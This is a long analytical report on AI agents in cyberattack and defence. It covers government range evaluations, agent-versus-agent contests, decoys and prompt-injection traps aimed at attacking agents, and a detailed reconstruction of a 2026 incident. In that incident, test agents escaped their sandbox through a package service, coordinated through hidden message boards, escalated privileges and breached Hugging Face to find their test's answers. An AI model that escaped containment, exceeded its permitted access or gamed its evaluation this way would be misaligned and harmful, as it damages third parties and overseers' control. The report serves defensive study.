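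In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

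There were too few attempts for small differences to mean much. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished The Last Ones nine times in total, their counts would differ by three or more over a third of the time by chance. The comparison with humans is also weak. tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design* estimates that the task would take an expert about 20 hours, but this figure is rough and deserves less weight than Stanford's direct comparison.

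The newest results come from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that this range, unlike the earlier one, has no planted route to compromise. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's Windows systems are divided into corporate, management and research sections, and the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a special workstation for administrators. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

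In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no credentials for the network's Windows systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. Its instructions included this objective but no guidance on how to reach it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, a larger budget or different instructions might have helped it. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But the difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

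GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some reports compare those five hours with the five months that AISI spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent that time building the test, not solving it. There is no measured human time for Zero Energy.

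The setup helped the agents. A mistake in a router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into an outer machine. Zorz also reports that AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on simulated machines, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The result is better evidence of what an agent can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version.

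*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, reached a slightly different conclusion about one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two results may be compatible, because Zero Energy had stronger protection than AISI's earlier ranges but was not fully hardened, given the missing updates and the disabled Windows feature.

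### Stolen passwords and new flaws

The designers of these tests often built credential use into the attack route, so a count of how often agents relied on reused or exposed credentials would mostly reflect what the designers had put in the network. A complete run of The Last Ones must include credential theft, and Mamun and colleagues designed both of their scenarios so that agents would advance by using credentials.

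Stanford's network is more informative because nobody planted its weaknesses. The participants already held valid student accounts. Jones lists four kinds of critical weakness that ARTEMIS found. One was server controllers that still had their default passwords, which gave ARTEMIS administrative control. The others were in name servers, a file store and remote-login services. The professionals also got in with default or weak passwords, and they used any further credentials they found to escalate their privileges.

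Some security evaluations went wrong in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic methods, including exposed credentials. Nobody had designed those routes as a test, so they are a better guide to what agents do when an easy way in exists.

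AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that agents can also break in without a credential. The agents started without any, and according to AISI's technical report they formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Removing exposed credentials would probably have stopped many of the simpler break-ins, but companies can no longer assume that an agent without a password will stop trying.

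### No defender and no cost for noise

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or defending agent watched for intruders or responded to them. At Stanford, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. Both the agents and the professionals might have scored lower if the staff had treated them as intruders.

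Failed attempts therefore carry little penalty in these tests, and a high score does not show that an agent could go unnoticed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at network attacks but scored only 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. That supports McKerchar's view that agents do not become stealthy just by becoming more capable. This is less reassuring for a company with nobody monitoring its network, because an intruder there doesn't need to be stealthy.

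The researchers also supplied the goals. This matters little for assessing directed attacks, in which a person would supply the goal anyway. The scores are much less useful for judging unsanctioned attacks, because an agent that can break into a network when told to may never try it otherwise. OpenAI's agents also had an assigned goal in a set of exercises called ExploitGym, but that goal did not include attacking Hugging Face.

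AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The results are therefore more relevant to someone who has got around the safeguards, or to a company running a model without them. They don't show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with tighter restrictions on higher-risk security work.

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or help from a person could raise the scores. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

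Agents now finish even the harder ranges, so Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

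## Experiments with agents on both sides

Adding a defending agent makes an attack test more realistic but harder to score. The attacker usually has a clear goal, such as reading a protected file. The defender has to keep the attacker out while customers continue to use the system, and some of the quickest ways to block an attacker also block customers.

### Twenty-three contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-and-defence contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator password for its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the network address of the opponent's machine.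 Each contest lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services went down.

Each contest had two teams, which gave 46 results for each role. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success.

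| What counts as success | Results out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval | p-value against initial access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% | |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% | 0.0193 |
| Defender patches and keeps the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender does both and nobody breaks in | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% | 0.21 |

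The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% came from defenders damaging their own service. They often changed remote-login settings or other configurations unrelated to any flaw, and the machine then failed its availability checks.

### Who won depends on the definition

The attack and defence rates in the table measure different outcomes. A defender could patch one flaw and still have its machine compromised through another. It could also fail the strictest test without any intrusion, if it patched nothing or its service went down for a while.

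The success rates for both attack and defence depend on how success is defined. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so defence succeeded in 71.7% of cases if it only had to keep them out. If the service also had to stay up and the flaw had to be fixed, the figure was 15.2%. Six of the 46 attacking agents captured an ordinary user's protected file, and one gained full control of a machine.

The sample suggests that these agents patched a flaw more often than they broke in, but it is too small to show that attack and defence were equally successful under the stricter definitions. For patching with full availability, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 22-point lead for the attackers to a 14-point lead for the defenders.

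The two teams in a contest also often got the same result. In 16 of the 23 contests, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did, presumably because some machines were easier to fix than others. Balassone and colleagues treated the 46 results as independent and called this conservative, but matched results can carry less information than the same number of independent trials.

Twelve contests ended in draws, and most often neither side captured anything and both kept their services running. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the contests weren't fully autonomous. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

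Balassone and colleagues present the study as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. It does show that attackers don't necessarily have an advantage when both sides start at the same time with the same model. But the defenders had administrator access from the start and could install patches without approval. Much of the argument for an attacker's advantage concerns companies where these conditions don't hold.

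### Newer models and whole networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), a study from the same company, tested Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker against defending agents on whole networks. The attacker had an hour to collect flags hidden on the machines, as in a capture-the-flag exercise.

Without a defender, the attacker took all six flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. Defending a single machine helped only a little. On the small network, the attacker went through an identical, undefended web server and still took four flags. On the larger network, it took between 18 and 21, depending on which machine had the defender. The attacker took no flags when every machine had a defending agent, or when one agent had administrator rights over all of them.

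On the large network, though, the defenders blocked incoming connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The researchers did not score uptime. The same defence would have done badly in the 23 contests and would have shut down the shop at Marlow.

The researchers also used two professional training ranges, where the defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrator passwords. In one range, which simulated a technology company, an unopposed attacker took control of 11 of the 13 discovered machines in just over four hours. It used default or reused credentials and ordinary administration tools, and exploited no software flaws.

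With a defender present, the attack took 12 hours and reached six machines, but the attacker still gained control of the company's central account system. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the logs, which had recorded the commands the defender used to set it.

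The defender won on the other range, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Attackers had earlier taken it over in about 48 hours spread over five sessions. This time the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, finished blocking it 16 minutes later and lost no machines. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block.

A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines on that range, but its own actions probably contributed little. It installed firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were in place before it started. On the technology company's network, the same model accidentally locked itself out after four hours, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.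 Each pairing had only one run on these ranges, so the results show how such defences can fail but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

During development, some attacking agents that were blocked extended their attacks to the platform running the exercise and the defender's own machine. The researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. A defence can therefore change an attacking agent's targets, which matters when a test shares equipment with real systems.

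AISI's Zero Energy range had no live defender. Separately, AISI has run agents in a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live ones. One basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity, so a defending agent that waited for that product's alerts would never have started work.

Even a defender that notices an attack may fail to act. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let defending agents request actions only from a fixed list and in a fixed format. The agents contained a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the other five, the software rejected a badly formed report, and in the fifth the agent decided no action was needed. These strict checks limit the damage a confused defender can do, but in four trials they also prevented a response to the attack.

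### Agents that learn from each other

Both sides can also improve by training against each other. In a small student project, an attacker and a defender built on the open model Qwen3.5-9B practised on the same four-machine network. The training rewarded the attacker for getting further into the network and the defender for closing flaws, and penalised the defender when the attacker made progress. After training, the attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes, up from 5% for the untrained model, and captured a user's protected file in 21%, up from 2%. The share of the defender's commands that ran correctly rose from 51% to 76%.

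Defenders that ran more commands correctly did not always defend better. In one episode, the defender methodically deleted flawed scripts from the web server while the attacker logged in to the same server with a stolen password.

The rewards also produced some useless behavior. The attacker at first kept running scans because each valid command earned a small reward, and later stopped after stealing credentials because the theft itself earned a large one. These results come from one training run, with no comparison agent trained against a passive network, so they can't show how much the live opponent contributed.

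A larger set of 840 simulated runs compared seven attackers under four kinds of defence: passive, reactive, proactive, and one that switched from reactive to proactive partway through. The most resilient attacker used a language model to choose goals and a separately trained network to choose each action. It also picked another route when it saw signs that the defender had undone its work. It succeeded in half of its 30 runs against the proactive defence, while every attacker without this two-level structure failed every time.

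Giving the attacker a memory of earlier episodes made little difference to its success rate against the proactive defence (53.3%) but lowered it from 100% to 70% against the reactive defence. Against the switching defence, the rate fell from 56.7% to 36.7%, a difference of six runs out of 30 that could easily be due to chance.

Du (2026), in *GenAI-Powered Autonomous Cyber Offense-Defense*, had language models take turns attacking and defending a simulated company. After each failed defence, the software updated the defender's instructions and rules. The attacker's success rate fell from 72% to 5% over six rounds. Much of this drop may come from the defender adapting to one small network and one opponent, so a new attacker might do considerably better.

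Simulations like these make it easy to repeat a comparison hundreds of times, which helps in choosing between designs, but their success rates probably transfer poorly to real companies. Many simulations represent an action as a choice from a menu, so an agent can "isolate a machine" without writing a command that works. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that agents trained this way do not transfer to production systems. Their own defenders failed by locking themselves out and by leaving a password in a log, and neither failure would appear in a simulation unless its designer had included it.

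### Decoys

A defender can also mislead the attacker with decoys or planted text. A decoy credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. A decoy service, often called a honeypot, is a fake server or web page that no customer has a reason to visit. Planted text is meant to change what an attacking agent does next.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates the use of planted instructions in decoy services to late 2024, when one group of researchers used them to make attacking agents reveal themselves and another used them to make attacking agents sabotage their own work. Developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions, which protects companies' own agents from hijacking but also protects attacking agents from defenders' traps.

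Ordinary decoys avoid this problem, but only if the attacker comes across them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put several decoys beside a web page that leaked a real key. The attacking agent ignored all of them, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. He then tried three arrangements in 20 sessions each, using a small model that already had the leak's location.

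| The page that leaked the key | Successful thefts | Attackers identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Still leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Serves a fake key with an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Revoking Marlow's leaked token accounted for all the measurable prevention, because the intruder could no longer use it. Also leaving a fake token in the same place let Marlow detect that someone had tried. In a separate cloud test, a decoy alarm cut off an attacker with a valid key within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests.

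Decoys normally give few false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, but legitimate agents may be less predictable. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but searched for others, used the "leaked" decoy key instead and lost its access. He therefore recommends short, reversible penalties. His tests used small local models. A more capable agent might avoid this mistake, or it might explore more widely and make it more often.

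Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a copy of the whole application. Before any attack, a language model read the application's source code and planned where to put fake pages and credentials. During an attack, simple fixed software watched for visitors who used a decoy or sent a suspicious request to a part of the application the plan had marked as risky. It then sent all their requests to an isolated copy containing fake secrets.

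The static version of this defence cut successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. ARTEX, an attack framework that intruders have also used in real attacks, succeeded on 20 of the same 40 tasks without the defence and in none of its 31 valid runs with it. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to none. In about half of the runs with decoys, ARTEX's attack still worked, but it broke into the copy and left the real application intact. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, so its operator would have received false information.

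Roh and colleagues did not compare switching visitors to a fake copy of the site with simply blocking them, so the study can't show how much the copy added. The software could also easily tell visitors apart because each attacker came through its own connection point. On a public website, an attacker who changed addresses would be treated as a new visitor. A customer wrongly identified as an attacker would be stuck on the fake site. The automated visitor used to test for this never triggered the switch, but it only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded a file.

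### Traps that steal from the attacker

Some decoys are designed to extract information from the attacking agent. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a fake service that adapts its replies to the attacker and eventually requests a key. The agent may then search its own environment, find the key its operator uses to pay for the language model, and send it to the defender.

The researchers tested eight attack tools with two models each, running each combination three times. Attacks on the real target succeeded in 79.2% of runs with the trap in place and 95.8% without it. The trap obtained a key in nine of 48 runs (18.8%). All nine involved the same two tools, and six of the ten failed attacks came from those tools running one of the models. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the trap would do against a tool outside the test.

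Claude models kept their keys by refusing the request, which they identified as an attempt to steal a credential. The tool Strix kept its key by running commands in a sandbox without access to it, so the key would have been safe even if the attack had fooled the model. Companies can protect their own agents in the same way.

### When the attacker expects a trap

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave two groups of attacking agents the same models, tools and targets. One group's instructions also explained the known signs of several widely used decoy services. The uninformed agents correctly identified 19% of the decoys and the informed agents 97%, while the rate of mistaking the real service for a decoy stayed at 0.7%. Both groups saw nearly the same evidence, so most of the difference came from knowing how to interpret it.

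These were public, open-source decoys, and researchers had already published the signs that identify them. A decoy that a defender builds from its own application would have no published list of signs, although an attacker could still test whether a secret works or whether a service gives the same response to every request. ARTEX sometimes ran checks like these. Its instructions were to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and verify them, but they included no method for detecting decoys. In one run it noticed that a debugging page reported success even for a closed connection, and concluded that the page was untrustworthy. But in five runs it called one item a decoy and still reported another planted secret as genuine.

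Expecting deception can also slow an attacker down. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an earlier study of 130 professional attackers, in which those who knew there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which items were fake. This expectation may not slow agents that have a reliable list of signs for spotting decoys, because they rarely mistake a real service for a trap.

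An informed attacker can sabotage a decoy as well as avoid it. *Rouxii* reports flaws that let an attacker disable one decoy service without triggering its basic health checks, and corrupt the information another gave out. A decoy is also more software for the defender to maintain, and a neglected one may show no activity because an attacker has switched it off. The most robust use is probably the one in Ghifiardi's experiment, where the decoy replaced a leak that the defender had already closed. An attacker who recognised that decoy could have left unnoticed, but would have gained nothing else.

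### Turning another agent against its owner

Attackers can also plant text in the messages an agent reads. Suppose Marlow's office agent accepts messages from its suppliers' agents, and one of those agents sends an invoice with a request to attach Marlow's account settings "for verification". The office agent has permission to read the settings and send email. If it complies, the attacker obtains Marlow's secrets without logging in to anything.

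Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, studied this risk in A2A, a standard that lets agents send each other tasks. The receiving agent treats a task from another agent as legitimate, so an attacker can use tasks to send it hostile instructions. In Han's attacks, the target agent only had to be fooled once, into installing a program. The program then carried out the remaining steps without the agent, so detecting the attack after installation would be too late.

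In ClawSafety, a benchmark that Han cites, attacks on personal agents succeeded between 40% and 75% of the time across 120 scenarios. A success rate alone doesn't show why the other attacks failed. Suppose two agents each resist 80 of 100 attacks. The first agent's model recognises and refuses all 80, while the second agent's model obeys every time but the surrounding software blocks 80 of the commands. Both agents get the same score, but only a list of forbidden commands protects the second, so more attacks could succeed as soon as someone connects a new tool that the list doesn't cover.

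Han records whether the model refused, started and then stopped, was blocked by the software while trying to finish, or succeeded. In the same experiments, models became much better at recognising malicious instructions when incoming content was labelled with its source and how far to trust it.

In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers mostly use fixed templates to design and test defences against indirect prompt injection (IPI). The same wording surrounds each hostile request in these templates, so a defence can do well by recognising that wording. When Ji and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at the weaknesses of particular defences, success rates rose up to fourfold against some and nearly fivefold against others. They also cite earlier work that got past 12 defences by repeatedly adjusting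 the attack.

Ji and colleagues still consider fixed templates a reasonable model of most real attackers, who usually know little about the target's defences and have limited computing power. That assumption is weaker when the attacker is an agent, which can easily send a message, read the reply and try a different wording.

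## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The intrusion by OpenAI's test agents lasted from July 8 to July 13, 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts, and OpenAI also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and transcripts. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main outside check on these accounts. It did not cover how far the agents got into either company's systems, so the figures on access and damage come from the companies. Both companies give times in UTC.

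### The test environment

In each ExploitGym exercise, an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own container (a walled-off software environment) with no direct connection to the internet.

The agents still needed software packages, and OpenAI supplied these through Artifactory, a package service that it ran on its own network. The service had internet access, which the agents lacked, so it downloaded packages for them and kept copies. All the agents could send it requests, and many logged in with the same credential. METR adds that the service did not isolate its users' activity, so agents in separate containers could see each other's package downloads.

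Under this design, an agent could reach the internet through the service if it got the service to fetch something other than a package. The service would then be a confused deputy.

### From a stray file to an outage

Agents began misusing the service more than two months before the intrusion. In the first known case, on April 20, an agent wrote a file to it. On May 8, during a training run, another agent needed documents from Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later an agent left a note asking for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. The shared credential let them write to the service as well as download from it, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

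By May 26, agents could make the service send requests to the wider internet. On the same day, other agents, which had some internet access by a separate route, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's own app-hosting service. OpenAI's agents were therefore using other people's Hugging Face tokens more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence that this led to it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

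On June 26, agents then escalated their privileges by exploiting a flaw in how the package service renewed credentials, which gave the shared credential administrator rights. They created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes, and by June 29 they were running their own commands on the service. The service's check on who could have administrator rights had failed. Sharing one credential made the failure worse because any agent that held it could try the same exploit.

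Late on July 4 the volume of agent activity knocked the package service offline, so the first loss of service in the incident was, in effect, OpenAI's own. Nobody had told the agents to overload the service, and nothing suggests that they were trying to. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account the next day, took the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 they brought up a rebuilt version without the old messages. They also removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Hacking exercises resumed on July 7.

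### Out of the sandbox

The new restrictions blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6. But at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent used the service to reach a public bug-tracking page.

Removing the shared credential had not been enough, because the rebuilt service still answered some requests from users who had not logged in. Agents used this anonymous access to create a new message board and later to obtain access tokens valid for a year. They tried to use those tokens to gain administrator rights but failed, so the repair against this worked for a while.

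On July 9 two agents separately gained root access, meaning full control, on the virtual machines that hosted their containers. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one of them when it tried to connect to the internet directly. The agent then reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, which the controls allowed to make outside connections. OpenAI (2026) gave a somewhat different account on July 21, in which the models moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. In its August report, written after a longer investigation, the company identified the package service as the main way out.

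The agents also needed somewhere outside OpenAI to work from. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, and the package service could relay only certain kinds of requests. On July 9 they found an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was using to run CyberGym, a set of exercises closely related to ExploitGym. They exploited a weakness in the application and gained root access inside the customer's container.

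Accounts differ on how well the application was protected. OpenAI says it required no login, but also records agents sharing a key for it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, describes the key as weak. Either way, the application's owner had left a machine that runs strangers' code open to the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face was launched from it.

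### From user tokens to production credentials

At 09:41 on July 10, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the message board. METR's account of the discovery mentions only two, so the agent may have confirmed the others afterwards. The tokens carried write access, so an agent could upload files as one of those users. Two simple controls had failed, since someone had published the tokens and nobody had revoked them.

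A user's token does not normally give access to a company's servers, but this one did because Hugging Face processes the datasets that its users upload. When a visitor asks to see the first rows of a dataset, a program called a production worker opens the file. At 04:35 on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how the workers read files. Three minutes later a worker returned its private settings, including production credentials, and within half an hour these were on the message board too.

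The flaw was previously unknown, so Hugging Face could not have patched it, but the company could have limited what the flaw exposed. The worker had credentials for the production system while it was opening files from strangers, so any flaw that let a file read the worker's settings would have revealed those credentials.

### From one worker to several clusters

The agents could now read some of Hugging Face's secrets but could not yet run commands on its servers. At 16:07 the same day, an agent gained that ability by using a second flaw, in how the workers handled a dataset's configuration. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, and they passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

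A compromised worker could obtain temporary credentials for the machine it ran on, and the permissions attached to them determined what it could access. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a set and could read information about the machine and its workload. The cluster, a group of machines managed by one control system, rejected the agent's requests for stored secrets because least privilege had kept the credentials' permissions narrow.

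One agent used a worker's permissions to get into a more privileged program, and from there gained root access to the underlying machine. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service credential to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it listed about 54 possible destinations and gained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. OpenAI also describes this access as read-only, so "administrator-equivalent" probably refers to how much the agent could see.

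Early on July 12, other agents started programs in two connected clusters, and at least one of these programs had access to the whole host machine. The agents could therefore change systems as well as read them. OpenAI says it took under 13 hours from the first command to get from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. Counting from when the worker exposed its credentials, it took about a day.

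The separation between systems failed at this stage. A program that prepares dataset previews had permissions that led in a few steps to the tool controlling access to everything else. In a passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists the weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata (the source of the temporary credentials), overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

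### Source code and private data

To access Hugging Face's source code, a user needed a key to the code repositories and had to connect through the company's private network. On the evening of July 11, agents found the repository key and a key for joining the private network among the secrets stored in Hugging Face's clusters. Anyone who could read those secrets could therefore get past both protections.

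At 22:59 on July 12, the agents used the network key to enrol their launchpad at Modal as a machine on Hugging Face's private network. Less than two hours later, they had downloaded four private code repositories. The key alone was evidently enough to enrol a machine, so requiring a person to approve each new one might have stopped them.

The agents took private data in a similar way. They obtained signing material, the secret that Hugging Face's systems use to produce valid tokens, then forged a token and used it to download a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes. They also took a smaller CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded those to a public dataset. Their aim was to get the CyberGym data, because they were looking for the answers to their own test or clues to how it was marked.

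Over the same weekend, the agents collected credentials for production databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. On July 13, one of them made a draft change to a private code repository, which triggered an automated build that sent a signal back over the network. The draft was closed and its branch deleted, and none of it reached the live product.

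Hugging Face ended the intrusion that day by cutting off the agents that were still running. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. It could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them.

### Two reconstructions of the same days

Hugging Face sorted the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 groups of related actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

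| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving into the clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 28% of the actions came on the first two days, before the agents had entered any of Hugging Face's servers. This is why MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes both a campaign of four and a half days and an intrusion of two and a half.

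Hugging Face's record runs from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, while OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion on July 8 and its precursors in the spring. According to the extracts that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face retrieved logs from the launchpad and matched them to records from its own servers. Its record starts later because it could not see the package service inside OpenAI, where the agents spent July 8. Its earliest entries come about six hours before OpenAI's first record of code running on the launchpad. These entries may show the agents trying to break into the launchpad, since the logs include material submitted to the application as well as commands.

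The count of 17,600 actions is a minimum because it excludes most of what happened inside OpenAI and anything the agents did through other relays that left no trace in Hugging Face's logs.

The two accounts also differ on the number of attackers. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", which is how the activity could look from a single launchpad. METR had the agents' transcripts and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an experimental OpenAI model that the company never meant to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

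### Other people's accounts

OpenAI says the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data. They only read from the other two and did not use them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that agents had entered a few more accounts this way in other evaluations.

The most heavily used account belonged to a customer of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents found the account's credential in a public archive of pasted text. From July 9 to July 13, they kept stolen credentials, attack code and other data in the account. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected the service beyond that account. Modal says the agents compromised its customer's container but not its platform.

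Those statements are more reassuring about the two platforms than about their customers. Strangers took control of the CyberGym application from its owner and used it for several days to attack another company. Similarly, the uploads went out under the names of the Hugging Face users whose tokens the agents had taken. The agents also passed traffic through public websites that share text, capture web requests and take screenshots. They did not break into those sites, but some of the traffic would have appeared to Hugging Face to come from ordinary web services.

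### Inside OpenAI's own systems

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others were attacking OpenAI. The company treats this as separate activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, although the agents used the same package service and Organization 1 account.

Starting on July 9, an agent tried to put an altered copy of a CyberGym program in the package service under the trusted program's name. Any test machine that loaded the copy would have run the agent's code. The agent succeeded in making the substitution, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the copy. On July 13, agents exploited another flaw to run code on the package service. They stole its signing key, forged an administrator credential, and regained the control they had lost after the outage.

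Six days later, agents running a different experimental model found the stolen signing key in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for forging credentials. The new agents used both to become administrators again. The signing key still worked because revocation had failed.

On the same day, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take over the machine running the package service. They then gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central credential store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that could have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. An alert about this activity led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

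In both break-ins, agents entered through a service that handled files for many users, found credentials that gave more access than the service needed, and used them to gain administrative access to a cluster.

### What was damaged, and what may have been missed

The harm to Hugging Face was mostly theft. The agents took credentials, source code, private datasets and some internal data. They altered its systems only by starting programs on its servers and making changes such as the draft in the code repository. Neither company has reported that the intrusion took Hugging Face's service offline.

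Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud provider used a setting that only simulates the action. This is evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but it concerns only one kind of command, and agents with those permissions could have sent the same commands without the setting.

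Hugging Face has described the customer content that the agents accessed in two ways. According to the text skybrian reproduces, they accessed only test solutions, which were stored in five datasets. According to Schneier's extract, the names and files of the five datasets only "suggest a connection" to the tests, which leaves open that some of the data was unrelated to them.

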